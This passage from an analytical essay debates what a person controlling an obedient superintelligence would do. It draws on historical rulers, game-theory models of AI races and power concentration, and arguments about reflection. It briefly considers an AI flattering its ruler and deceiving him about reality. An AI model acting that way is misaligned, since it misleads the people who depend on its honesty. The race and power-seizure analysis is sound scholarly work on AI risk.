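A modest version of the argument needs only the first premise. When a reader doubted that a ruler would seek moral progress, Herd replied that he didn't expect anyone's values to change. The ruler would only have to tell the AI to make life better for people, and since this would require almost no sacrifice, a little goodwill would be enough. The other four premises support a stronger claim, that a ruler who began as a mediocre person would improve. Herd expects most people to end up wanting others to be free and happy, while keeping a large share of the universe for their own projects.

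Herd uses "purify" to mean that a person's beliefs and wishes would become more consistent. That would be good if the person wished others well overall, but someone who on balance wanted others to suffer would want it more consistently. For the people most likely to gain control, he puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99% and the chance of a truly horrible one at 1–10%.

Those two ranges leave almost no room for a future that is merely dull or stunted. Herd thinks such a future probably wouldn't last, because the ruler would eventually think of something more interesting. One reader compared this view to that of a Christian who can't imagine anyone living without God and never reconsidering.

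### The size of the gap

cousin_it thinks that mistreatment depends mostly on the difference in power between two people, and little on anything else about the stronger one's situation. He imagines a head of department who is ruder to the junior clerk than to the senior clerk. The gap between a superintelligence's controller and everyone else would be the largest in history. He also expects the ruler's morals to drift over time, probably towards self-importance and a sense that other people are less real.

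It is hard to choose between these views from history, because rulers who gained power usually became less accountable, as cousin_it's theory requires, but seldom became safe in Herd's sense, since they had more to lose. The most useful cases involve people with great power over others and little to fear from them. Herd and cousin_it use four cases that come close to this, and in each we can ask whether the harm came from need, rivalry, indifference or pleasure.

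### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Leopold II was a constitutional king in Belgium, and from 1885 to 1908 he also owned the Congo Free State. The historian Vandersmissen calls him its "almost unassailable sovereign". Officials and company agents there forced villagers to gather wild rubber, often by holding women hostage until the men had met a quota. Soldiers flogged, mutilated and killed people who brought in too little. Estimates of the deaths run into the millions, though there was no census to check them against.

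To explain Leopold's conduct in the Congo, Herd points to the rubber and cousin_it to the power. The political scientist Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, gives a third explanation, that Leopold needed broad public support in Belgium but only a small group of supporters in the Congo. He writes in *Dateline Congo* that a ruler who relies on a few people does best to keep those few "fat and happy", even if everyone else is miserable. To check whether racism was the main cause, he compares Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, a Congolese dictator who later ruled the same country.

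Leopold never visited the Congo, so he can't have enjoyed watching what happened there. He wanted money, and he cared too little about the Congolese to give any of it up for them. This supports Herd's view of the motive. But Leopold wanted money in Belgium too, and a parliament and voters stood in his way there, as cousin_it would expect.

Roes, in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo*, objects to the usual focus on Leopold's character and describes a culture of violence with many causes and many participants. Vandersmissen reports that newer research has refuted the idea that Leopold built his empire alone. Machines that followed orders exactly would not add their own brutality to the ruler's, as colonial soldiers did, but they also would not report his brutality to the newspapers. Missionaries, a shipping clerk and a British consul publicized the abuses in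 the Congo, and the campaign they started helped force Leopold to hand the territory over to Belgium in 1908.

The violence declined after that, under a government that had to answer to a parliament. But wild rubber was also running out, and plantations in Asia soon produced rubber more cheaply. The Congolese gained some protection at about the same time as their rulers lost a reason to terrorise them, so it is unclear which change did more to reduce the violence.

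### Native Americans

cousin_it says that the early United States did not need Native Americans, and Herd says that it wanted their land. Both are true, and the order of events suggests how they fit together. Around the Great Lakes, French, British and American officials long needed Native nations as trading partners and as allies against one another. The historian Richard White has described the compromises that this produced, which lasted until about 1815. Once the United States no longer had to compete with other powers for Native allies, it had much less reason to compromise. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, and thousands of Cherokee died during their expulsion from the south-east.

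Settlers had wanted the land all along, but Native nations could no longer deter them from taking it. Someone who controlled a superintelligence might also want land that people lived on, even with resources to spare, and those people would be no better protected than the Native nations were.

Some of the later harm came from moral conviction. From 1879 the federal government ran boarding schools, far from the reservations, that punished Native children for speaking their own languages. Many of the people in charge believed they were rescuing the children, so neither wealth nor safety would have given them a reason to stop. Need, rivalry, indifference and pleasure explain this poorly. cousin_it fears a well-meaning ruler of this kind. Herd also lists among the main risks a basically good person who makes a huge moral mistake and never corrects it.

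### Famine in India and China

cousin_it's Indian example is meant to show that people do better when they hold power over their own affairs. Under British rule, he says, regular famines killed many millions, and they stopped at once when India became independent in 1947. The contrast is real. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed between two and four million people, and India has had nothing comparable since, despite severe droughts.

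The change was less sudden than he suggests, though. No famine between the early 1900s and 1943 matched the enormous ones of the late nineteenth century, partly because officials had drawn up relief plans and railways could move grain. In 1943, rivalry between empires created the emergency in Bengal, which starved during a war with Japan as food prices soared. Indifference to poor villagers made the famine far more deadly, as the authorities gave priority to the army and to industrial workers in Calcutta, and London was slow to spare ships for grain.

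The economist Amartya Sen credits elections and a free press with preventing famine in independent India. Newspapers report hunger early, and a government that faces voters can't ignore it. China was also free of foreign rule but had neither protection, and famine killed tens of millions of people there between 1959 and 1961.

Herd attributes most deaths under dictatorships to incompetence and bad information. Mao had China's sparrows killed because they ate grain, although they also ate insects that destroyed it. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years. A superintelligence would have warned against both plans.

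But a ruler can cause his own ignorance. In July 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao about the failures of his economic programme. Mao dismissed him and continued the programme, and the deadliest year of the famine followed. Herd could reply that Mao saw Peng as a rival, and that a secure ruler would have read the letter more calmly. Even so, Mao had the facts and chose to punish the man who supplied them.

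### Russian serfdom

Most Russian nobles inherited their serfs, so they weren't selected for ruthlessness, and they had nearly unlimited power over them. This makes the nobles a better guide to ordinary people with power than most dictators. Herd thinks that some of the worst abuses happened when an owner faced ruin and tried to extract more money from the serfs. He also notes that the nobles competed for status, and that sexual exploitation was probably not rare.

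Money can't explain every case. In 1768 the authorities convicted Darya Saltykova, a rich noblewoman, of killing 38 of her serfs, most of them women and girls. The serfs were no threat to her, and their deaths made her poorer. Officials had ignored complaints about her for years before Catherine the Great had the case investigated. Saltykova was notorious for being so extreme, but the records are a poor guide to how many owners enjoyed milder cruelty, because in 1767 Catherine forbade serfs to petition her against their owners. If someone like Saltykova controlled superintelligence, no higher authority could stop them.

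In most of this history, the powerful harmed people out of need or rivalry, which supports Herd's view. Their victims also had no way to punish them for it, which supports cousin_it's. An obedient superintelligence would remove much of the motive for harm and all of the leverage the victims had left.

### When a ruler no longer needs anyone

The economist Mancur Olson used a story about bandits to explain why selfish rulers often look after their subjects. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out gains more by taking only part of what people produce, because people who expect to lose everything have no reason to work.

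Suppose people would produce 100 units a year if the settled bandit took nothing, and that they produce 100 × (1 − t) if he takes a share t. His income is then 100 × t × (1 − t), which is highest when he takes half. People produce 50 units, he gets 25, and they keep 25. He will also pay for a road if it raises production by more than twice its cost, since he collects half of the increase. He therefore gives his subjects roads and protection from other thieves, although he cares nothing for his subjects.

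Now suppose he acquires machines that can do any work. Keeping his subjects is profitable only if the land and energy they use would earn him less than 25 units in some other way. If machines could use the same resources to produce 30, a purely selfish ruler would gain 5 by getting rid of the people. He would no longer have any reason to overwork or rob them, or to build them a road.

This matters less the richer the ruler is. Five units is a lot to a bandit with an income of 25, but very little to a ruler whose machines produce a million. A ruler that rich would leave the people alone if he had even slight goodwill. Olson's reasoning therefore offers no reassurance about a completely selfish ruler, while the profit hardly matters if the ruler has some goodwill.

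*The Dictator's Handbook*, which Bueno de Mesquita wrote with Alastair Smith, makes a similar argument about loyalty. Dictators have to pay the generals, police chiefs and officials who keep them in power, and one who spent that money on hospitals might soon face a coup. If machines did the work of those supporters, a dictator who wanted to build hospitals could do so without risking a coup, but a democratic leader who builds them to satisfy millions of voters could stop without losing office.

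Herd agrees that an autocrat in this position would treat people according to preference alone. He considers this hopeful because he thinks most people's preferences are good enough. But cousin_it thinks people would have lost the only protection that ever worked.

### What a bad leader might want on reflection

A ruler's first wishes might not last. A person's extrapolated values are what they would want after learning all the relevant facts and reflecting for as long as they liked. Writers on LessWrong often call these a person's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), although Eliezer Yudkowsky meant that term for the combined values of many people.

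Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, asks what Putin would do with the world if he had everything he wanted, didn't need to hold on to Russia, and could make himself wiser. Habryka calls Putin "probably a pretty bad man" but is more than 90% confident that the result would be better than an empty universe or one ruled by an AI with inhuman values. He is arguing against people who would rather rush to build dangerous AI in America than risk letting China's leader shape the future.

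Habryka's first reason comes from *The Dictator's Handbook*. Dictators fake elections and dispose of disloyal generals because they would otherwise lose power, and Putin probably does not enjoy it. Habryka also thinks competence matters much more than wickedness in reaching the top, and guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil. He says that people exaggerate how depraved foreign enemies are, and that even bad leaders have friends, people they love and a sense of beauty.

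Habryka takes revenge more seriously. A ruler might torture an enemy forever, or thousands of enemies, and still fill the rest of the universe with happy people. For the suffering to outweigh that good, the ruler would have to create vast numbers of new victims, and Habryka thinks very few people would want to. He also doubts that a ruler would cause much suffering by creating minds to serve or admire him. The most efficient source of beef would be a mass of muscle cells that feels nothing, and he expects that the most efficient admirer would feel nothing either.

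One reader noticed that this last argument, about efficiency, counts against happiness as much as against suffering. If a selfish ruler's admirers would be too specialised to suffer, they would also be too specialised to enjoy their lives. The ruler would have to care about what others feel to fill the universe with happy people, and a ruler who can care about others' happiness for its own sake might care about their suffering in the same way. The argument therefore makes both very good and very bad outcomes less likely.

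Other readers expected cruelty to survive reflection. Thane Ruthenis wrote that plenty of people enjoy terrorising others, apart from any pleasure they take in being admired. A zealot who stopped believing in God might still feel that a just world contains a hell. Kaj Sotala described a hatred so obsessive that no amount of suffering by the enemy satisfies it. Someone who felt this way might see that reflection could weaken the hatred, and decide to protect it so that the enemy would not escape. Sotala also pointed out that Stalin and the Kims of North Korea became more brutal once nobody could restrain them.

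Habryka thinks hatred of that kind is a malfunction that few people would endorse after thinking it over, and he puts the chance that Putin values torture for its own sake at about 3%. Stalin's history is ambiguous, because he had crushed his rivals but still feared plots and war. But it does show a gap in Herd's argument, since security can calm only people who believe they are secure, and a paranoid ruler might suspect even the AI.

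A selfish ruler might also want very few people around. Ruthenis suggested that such a person could save nearly all the universe's resources to prolong their own life, and keep only a small circle of people who lived and died at their whim. Trillions of happy strangers would then never exist to outweigh the victims. Habryka answered that nearly everyone wants children, who want children in turn, so the population would eventually fill the cosmos. But this ruler could forbid other people to have children, and would have a reason to, since each new person would use energy that the ruler was saving.

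### Flattering advisers

Good reflection depends on good information, and cousin_it doubts that a ruler would tolerate an honest AI. He says rulers have always wanted yes-men, and cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict what the government does. A flattering AI would let a ruler lose touch with reality, as some autocrats with human flatterers have.

Herd replies that a superintelligence that flattered people without realizing it would not be very intelligent. The ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember having asked, whereas people who deceive themselves usually don't notice. He thinks the sort of person who seizes control would consider asking for flattery weak. But he concedes in a footnote that leaders tend to surround themselves with flatterers, that people avoid those who raise painful questions, and that these tendencies could lead a ruler to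 order the AI to flatter.

A ruler could also hear only the truth and still learn little about how to treat people. An AI can correct a false belief about what causes poverty, but if the ruler knows that people are suffering and doesn't care, there may be no false belief to correct. One reader of the debate added that an honest AI would still have to choose which truths to mention. It might point out contradictions in the ruler's morals, or it might say, just as truthfully, that the ruler would feel more fulfilled after studying Confucianism or Christianity. The AI's designers could therefore influence a ruler who believed he was thinking for himself.

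### Whether the ruler would reflect at all

Zach Stein-Perlman raised the possibility, while saying he had no strong view on it, that even with an obedient superintelligence Putin would very probably not reflect or change his mind on anything crucial. Habryka finds this hard to imagine. He says Putin understands the value of intelligence and would have to work hard to stay the same over centuries. Another reader answered that Putin could become far more intelligent without ever questioning his values, and might use the extra intelligence to protect them.

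Having centuries to reflect would help a ruler become better only if nothing removed the wish to improve first. A reader of the Herd debate described the hopeful view as a small, constant chance each day that the ruler asks for help in becoming a better person. If that were all, the ruler would almost certainly ask eventually. But each day also brings some chance of a request that makes the ruler stop wanting to improve, such as a permanent state of bliss or an unshakable faith. If the daily chances of the good and bad requests are p and q, and both are small, the chance that the good request comes first is about p ÷ (p + q). If the bad request is twice as likely on any given day, that chance is about one in three, however long the ruler has to reflect.

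*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a reply to Habryka from May 2026, makes the related point that if Hitler gained perfect knowledge and complete control over his own mind, the result could depend on which came first. If the knowledge came first, he might realise that he had blamed Jews for problems with other causes, and stop hating them. If the control came first, he might make his hatred permanent before learning anything, for fear that learning would change him.

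Commenters disputed how likely the second path is. One thought it would be very odd for people to prevent themselves from changing their minds. Another said religious people might do so to make sure they never lost their faith. He would want some safeguard himself, and would let his future self change only if it could persuade a copy of his present self. A third argued that Hitler hated Jews because of false beliefs about them, so preserving the hatred without the beliefs would serve none of his purposes. Someone replied that he might still enjoy feeling superior.

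The same post describes a third group besides the kind and the cruel, people who would ruin the future without wanting to hurt anyone. A ruler might decide that death gives life its meaning and make everyone mortal, or conclude that humanity is a disease of the planet. Others might accidentally damage their own minds while trying to improve them. These rulers could have plenty of goodwill, so they are a problem even if Herd is right about most people. As a remedy, he suggests putting a small cooperative group in charge instead of one person, so that an unusual member could not decide alone.

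### What the probabilities rest on

| Who | The guess |
|---|---|
| Herd | 90–99% that one ruler leads to good or very good results, and 1–10% that the results are truly horrible |
| Habryka | Over 90% that Putin's extrapolated values are better than nothing |
| *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* | 5–50% of people would still want others to suffer after gaining complete security |
| A commenter on that post | About 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, and about 10% of those likely to gain power |

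The figures use different standards. Habryka compares a future under Putin with an empty universe, a much lower bar than Herd's "good". Habryka also assumes Putin already has a capable AI that does what Putin truly wants, and says most ways Putin might gain control would go worse. The 5–50% range is "a very rough estimate", according to the post that gives it, and Herd describes his own guesses as unreliable.

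Small differences between these numbers could matter a lot, depending on how bad the worst futures are. A 10% chance of a terrible future cancels out a 90% chance of a good one if the terrible future is nine times as bad as the good one is good. At 1%, it would have to be ninety-nine times as bad. One of Habryka's critics would rather have no future at all than a new paradise in which one person suffered the longest torture physically possible. Habryka asked another critic whether a wonderful life would be worth living if it included a tenth of a second of torture every ten thousand years. That critic replied that eternal torture may be worse than the same amount of pain in scattered moments, and that one person's happiness may not make up for another's agony. This dispute is about ethics, so better evidence about rulers would not settle it.

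Evidence could help test some of Herd's premises. The free-gift experiment at Berkeley, in which three of 53 people consistently refused to give a stranger anything, is relevant to the first, although the stakes were tiny. To test the second, historians could compare how rulers treated their subjects before and after a threat to the throne disappeared. The commenter who guessed 1% and 10% looked at hereditary rulers with fairly easy lives and judged that about half had ruled well, while the others had served the nobles around them and neglected commoners. Another reader was suspicious of the claim about the nobles, because people have always had reasons to say that the king was good and his advisers had deceived him.

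Researchers could also test how much people want honest advice. Many people already choose whether an AI system is blunt or gentle with them, and researchers could check whether those with more power choose differently. Habryka suggested surveying people on whether they would want to keep beliefs they knew to be false.

The fourth and fifth premises are much harder to test, because they concern what a person would do over centuries. The longest recorded human life lasted 122 years, and nobody has ever lived in complete safety with a superintelligence to consult.

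## Competition among several holders of superintelligence

Herd's hopes for a sole ruler depend on the ruler having nothing to fear. If several people, companies or governments each controlled a superintelligence, they would have reason to fear one another, and even those who didn't want to be rich or rank first might stop sharing. Whatever a holder spent on ordinary people could not go towards chips, power plants and defences, so a rival who shared nothing could pull ahead.

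cousin_it therefore expects the least generous holders to win and little of the abundance to survive, because rivals can use up any amount of resources in competing, and someone who refuses to compete gets taken over. Herd replies that holders could not go on piling up weapons forever without using them, so the most intense competition would probably be brief, and that even 1% of a fast-growing total would be ample while it lasted.

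### What generosity would cost

A holder who gave away a small share of its wealth would fall behind its rivals only slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two holders start with equal fortunes that double every year, and that one gives away 1% at the end of each year. The giver would have about 90% of the rival's wealth after ten years and half of it after 69. The tenth gift alone would be worth about nine times the giver's original fortune. A holder who gave away 10% a year would fall to half the rival's wealth in less than seven years. cousin_it's prediction is therefore plausible if gifts are large or the contest is long, while Herd's is plausible if gifts are small and the contest is short, unless a lead of a few percent would let a rival win outright.

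Competition weeds out holders who spend resources on others during the contest, but a patient altruist could spend nothing on others until the contest was won, then give away almost everything. Ordinary people would have to survive the wait, though, and a holder who had neglected them for years might have stopped thinking about them.

How much the rivals would use up depends on what they stand to lose. In a model that the economist Gordon Tullock made popular, each side's chance of winning a prize equals its share of the total spending. Two rivals each spend a quarter of the prize's value, which leaves half of it, while ten rivals together spend nine-tenths. If the prize were an economy that had grown a millionfold, the tenth left for the winner would still be a hundred thousand times the size of today's economy. Tullock's rivals hold back because if they lose, they lose only the prize and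 what they spent, but a holder who expected to die after losing might spend everything.

Research on arms races gives some support to Herd's view that the contest would settle down. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon, 2011) models two equally strong states that repeatedly decide whether to build weapons and whether to attack. In one possible outcome, they stop building once neither could gain enough from a sudden buildup, though they still have to pay for the weapons they keep. Herd doubts that rivals with powerful AI could reach a lasting balance, since they would keep inventing new weapons and better AI. He expects the leaders to sabotage everyone else, with America and China as the one plausible exception, because each could deter the other with nuclear weapons. The stability he expects may therefore come from one side winning, which would bring back the problem of a single ruler.

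Rivalry doesn't always harm bystanders. Rival European powers once courted Native nations, and rival holders of superintelligence might court ordinary people if they needed votes, customers or soldiers. But with obedient machines, they would have little reason to do so.

### A game in which rank matters

Sharing becomes harder still if the holders care about rank. As an illustration with invented payoffs, suppose two holders each decide whether to share new resources or grab as much as they can. If both share, each gets 10. If only one grabs, the grabber gets 8 and the other gets 1, because the struggle wastes some of the resources. If both grab, each gets 3.

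Suppose first that neither holder cares about rank. Each should then do what they expect the other to do, since sharing yields 10 rather than 8 if the other shares, and grabbing yields 3 rather than 1 if the other grabs. The only obstacle to sharing is trust, and each should share if they think the other is more than 50% likely to do so.

Suppose that each holder subtracts a fraction a of the other's payoff from their own. Sharing with someone who shares is then worth 10 − 10a, and grabbing from that person is worth 8 − a, so grabbing is better once a exceeds 2/9, or about 0.22. Grabbing was already the better choice against someone who grabs, and concern for rank increases its advantage. When a is above 2/9, each holder therefore does better by grabbing, whatever the other does.

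| What happens | Value to a holder with no concern for rank | Value to a holder with a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both share | 10 | 7.5 |
| The holder grabs and the other shares | 8 | 7.75 |
| Both grab | 3 | 2.25 |
| The holder shares and the other grabs | 1 | −1 |

At a = 0.25, both holders grab and end up with 2.25, although both would prefer the 7.5 they could have had by sharing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust no longer helps, because each holder would grab even if certain that the other would share.

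Even a weaker concern for rank makes sharing require more trust. With a = 0.1, a holder should share only if the other is at least 69% likely to share, and with a = 0.2 the threshold rises to 94%. Goodwill would lower it to 15% if each holder added a quarter of the other's payoff instead of subtracting it.

These results depend on the payoffs. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argues that concern for relative gains matters much less if the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, and less still with more than two competitors. If a lone grabber got 4 instead of 8, *a* would have to exceed 2/3 for grabbing from someone who shared to be the better choice. With three holders, each comparing themselves with the average of the other two, a grabber who did the same total damage would spread it over two rivals, and the threshold would double from 2/9 to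 4/9. But the extra rival would make no difference if grabbing meant taking over the world, since that would hurt every rival as badly as it would hurt a single one.

### Safety and pride

A holder that doesn't care about rank might still count a rival's gains as its own losses, out of fear. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) uses a simple game to argue that states care about relative gains because of the constraints they face, whereas earlier theorists had attributed this concern to what states want. A government that wants only prosperity has to worry about a neighbour's growth if the neighbour could use it to attack, but it can stop worrying if the neighbour would lose more than it gained by attacking.

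Relative power matters for safety when a lead would let one holder defeat the others before they could respond, and much less when each could survive an attack and retaliate. A holder who only wants to be safe needs just enough strength to deter attack, while one who wants the widest possible lead will always want more. But with superintelligence, even a purely defensive holder might never feel they had enough, since a rival's AI could invent something unexpected at any time.

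Strong defences would not necessarily lead to peace either. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) argues that a greater advantage for attackers can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions, although most scholars think that the world is more dangerous when technology favours attackers.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) suggests that people in a race are more afraid of falling behind than eager to extend a lead. In the experiment, 338 people played an imaginary AI race in pairs. Each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

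The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The state of the race seemed to matter more. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.9 times as high after the opponent had made one, and players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead. Players who wanted the largest possible lead would have kept taking risks after they got in front.

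Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and the effect of being ahead was unclear in some analyses. Also, a setback in the game hurt only the person who took the risk, while an accident with superintelligence could hurt everyone.

### Races to build superintelligence

The same pressures exist before anyone has a superintelligence. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of caution from 0 to 1, and the team with the highest value of skill minus caution wins. The winner's level of caution is the probability that its AI works and does not cause a disaster.

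Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. Being slightly less careful improves a team's chance of winning, which is worth more if enmity is high, but makes a disaster more likely if the team does win. These effects balance when

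caution = μ ÷ (e × n)

where n is the number of teams and μ measures how much skill matters. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With μ = 1, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 are completely careful. If their enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster is 50%, and with five such teams it is 80%.

A selfish team that expects to get nothing if a rival wins has an enmity of 1, even if it doesn't hate the rival, because the rival's success is worth no more to it than a disaster. If each team could trust the winner to leave the loser half as well off as if it had won, enmity would fall to 0.5, and two teams with μ = 1 would have no reason to cut corners. A race can therefore become more dangerous if the teams expect the winner to hoard, even if the winner would have shared.

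*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, firms put a larger share into speed as their number grows. Beyond a critical number, they keep racing even though achieving AGI would on average make them worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe that another firm caused, so it might as well stay in and hope to win.

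Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much a race might speed up AI development. In the scenario, three laboratories go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months and have about a 6% chance of causing one.

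The laboratories in Gan's model hurry because each wants the commercial prize that tends to go to whoever arrives early, and because each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If each laboratory instead counted all the danger it added, the chance would fall from 75% to 33%.

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories race at the speed he assumes. If the chance of catastrophe started at 25%, the common rule would reduce it to about 4%. When Gan lowers the prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter, the danger from racing falls from 75% to 49%. The laboratories in his model care about profit, not rank, so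 an agreement to share the winnings might slow even selfish companies.

If a single laboratory slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would slow somewhat too, but the danger would fall only 27% as much as it would if the rule applied to every laboratory.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. In their model, disaster becomes possible once AI capabilities get ahead of safety. If the danger is slight, both firms race. If it is great enough, they will not race forever, because each has too much to lose, and self-interest can keep both at a safe pace without any law. For dangers in between, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other, as in the sharing game without concern for rank.

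The models give conflicting results on secrecy. In Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when two teams with μ = 1 and an enmity of 1 learn how skilled they both are, because close rivals take more risks. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, since a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' older model choose how cautious to be only once, so they can't use what they learn to deter cheating. Real companies and governments can usually respond to one another, so openness looks more useful than that model suggests.

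### Companies and states

The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Governments may fear for their country's survival as well as its income. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might therefore accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind a rival. In the model presented in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe that would harm both sides restrains neither, because each expects to suffer it whoever builds the AI. Each side therefore acts on its fear that the other will build it first.

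*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a front-runner who can pause from a position of strength and a laggard who may want to cut corners to catch up, and argues that self-interest could still lead countries to a moratorium. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a first-mover advantage can make firms release AI too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments.

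Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that America and China are not in a real race, and that such a race would not be worth running. If they are right, believing in the race may do more harm than the rivalry itself, because a government that expects its rival to grab what it can has a reason to grab first.

### Few holders or many

Herd would reduce the danger from rivals by having as few of them as possible. He is happy for many people to own AI until it can invent terrible weapons or rapidly build better AI. After that, each new owner is another person who might attack the rest or try to seize power, a danger he had already discussed in 2024 in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*. An attacker would need only one kind of attack that the defenders couldn't stop. Herd thinks that preventing attacks would require watching everyone very closely, which would give the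 watchers the power that wide ownership was meant to prevent.

cousin_it replies that defences improve along with attacks. Other people's AI could find cures, help the police and protect computers, and the largest weapons would be the easiest to detect. He expects ordinary people to use their AI mainly to look after themselves and to resist the powerful in small ways. A reader objected that he was betting on defence to win against every weapon that anyone ever invents. cousin_it answered that even now only powerful countries can build nuclear weapons. He conceded that some future weapon might be an exception, but he thinks the danger from overlords is much more certain.

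An example with invented numbers shows what they disagree about. Suppose that 1% of people would use a superintelligence to do something terrible, and that a successful attack would be as bad as rule by such a person. A sole holder picked at random would have a 1% chance of being malicious, and nobody could stop that person. A thousand holders would include about ten malicious people. To keep the total danger at 1%, the other holders would have to limit each attacker's chance of success to about one in a thousand. If 2% of people were malicious, they would need about the same level of defence, because the danger from a sole holder would also double.

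But cousin_it also expects many rulers who are not malicious to treat people terribly. If half of all sole rulers did this, a thousand holders would be safer than one as long as each of the ten attackers had less than about a 7% chance of success. Which is safer therefore depends on what an ordinary person would do with absolute power as much as on how well defences work.

Herd also doubts that wide ownership would protect people from the powerful. If the leaders had AI strong enough to stop everyone else from building terrible weapons, they could probably use it to crush resistance too. He accepts that weaker AI owned by ordinary people might still make oppression harder, much as some people believe private gun ownership does.

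Most of the race models support Herd's position on the number of holders. In Gan's calculation, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two racing laboratories to 81% with four or five. However, these models cover only disasters that harm everyone and leave out how the winner would treat people. They also include remedies that don't require fewer holders, since three laboratories under Gan's common rule are far safer than two that race.

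The laboratories Gan describes would slow down just as much if they all published every discovery immediately, because none could get ahead. But he notes that in practice companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would benefit from whatever they released. Herd would add that anyone who wanted to build a weapon would benefit too.

Many people could use a superintelligence without each being able to change what it was willing to do. One reader of the debate would keep today's arrangement, in which most people who can pay have access to leading AI under its maker's restrictions, but would let the public choose those restrictions more democratically and make it much harder for the company, hackers or a head of state to take over the system. Herd suggests that encryption, and AI systems that anyone can inspect, might also let many parties jointly watch for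 weapons without exposing people's private lives. These arrangements could guard against both reckless owners and overlords. But the people now racing to build superintelligence would have to accept them before anyone had won, and whoever expected to win would gain the least from agreeing.

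## Whether wealth held today would fix everyone's rank for good

A few people could hoard wealth on a huge scale even if nobody seized control of a superintelligence. If courts and elected governments survive, and people go on owning companies, land and machines as they do now, those who were rich when AI replaced human work might stay rich forever. Everyone else would then be a permanent underclass, though perhaps a comfortable one, since a tiny share of a vast economy would pay for that.

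### How ranks could freeze

Rudolf Laine, who blogs as L Rudolf L, described this future in his 2024 essay on capital after AGI. He starts from the point that money is currently bad at buying talent. Rich people who want to achieve something difficult have to find the right people, often can't tell who they are, and may find that the best ones care more about their own projects than about a salary. The Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop, beat the well-funded Samuel Langley to powered flight. Laine's other example is weaker. He says that Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, lost to SpaceX despite having much more money for most of its history, but a reader replied that SpaceX had never had less.

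Once AI can do any job, money can buy copies of the best talent. Anyone who can pay for the chips will be able to run a brilliant AI scientist, and an investor could fund hundreds of AI-run start-ups without looking for founders. Laine thinks most other ways for unknown people to gain influence would become harder too. Science would soon stop being one of them, because AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check. Politics might remain open longest, because voters will probably want human politicians.

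Without wages or new businesses, people could change their rank only by investing. Scott Alexander's response to Laine, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, says that investing would leave the ranks fixed because everyone would have about equally good AI investment advisers and so earn the same return. After thousandfold growth, someone who started with $1 million would have $1 billion, and someone who started with $100,000 would have $100 million, still a tenth as much.

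In Laine's best case, society would resemble a richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil, and everyone would live well. People would be important because of what a relative did before AGI, such as working at OpenAI, much as noble families once traced their rank to an ancestor who fought in a famous battle.

### Whether shares of wealth would stay the same

Equal returns would keep relative wealth fixed only if people also spent the same fraction of what they own. If the person with $1 million spent 3% of their wealth every year and the person with $100,000 spent 1%, they would be equally rich after about 113 years. If they swapped spending rates, the richer person would go from having ten times as much as the other to having a hundred times as much in the same period. Today poorer people usually have to spend a larger share of their wealth, but after thousandfold growth neither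 of these two would need to spend much, and whoever spent the smaller share would gain on the other.

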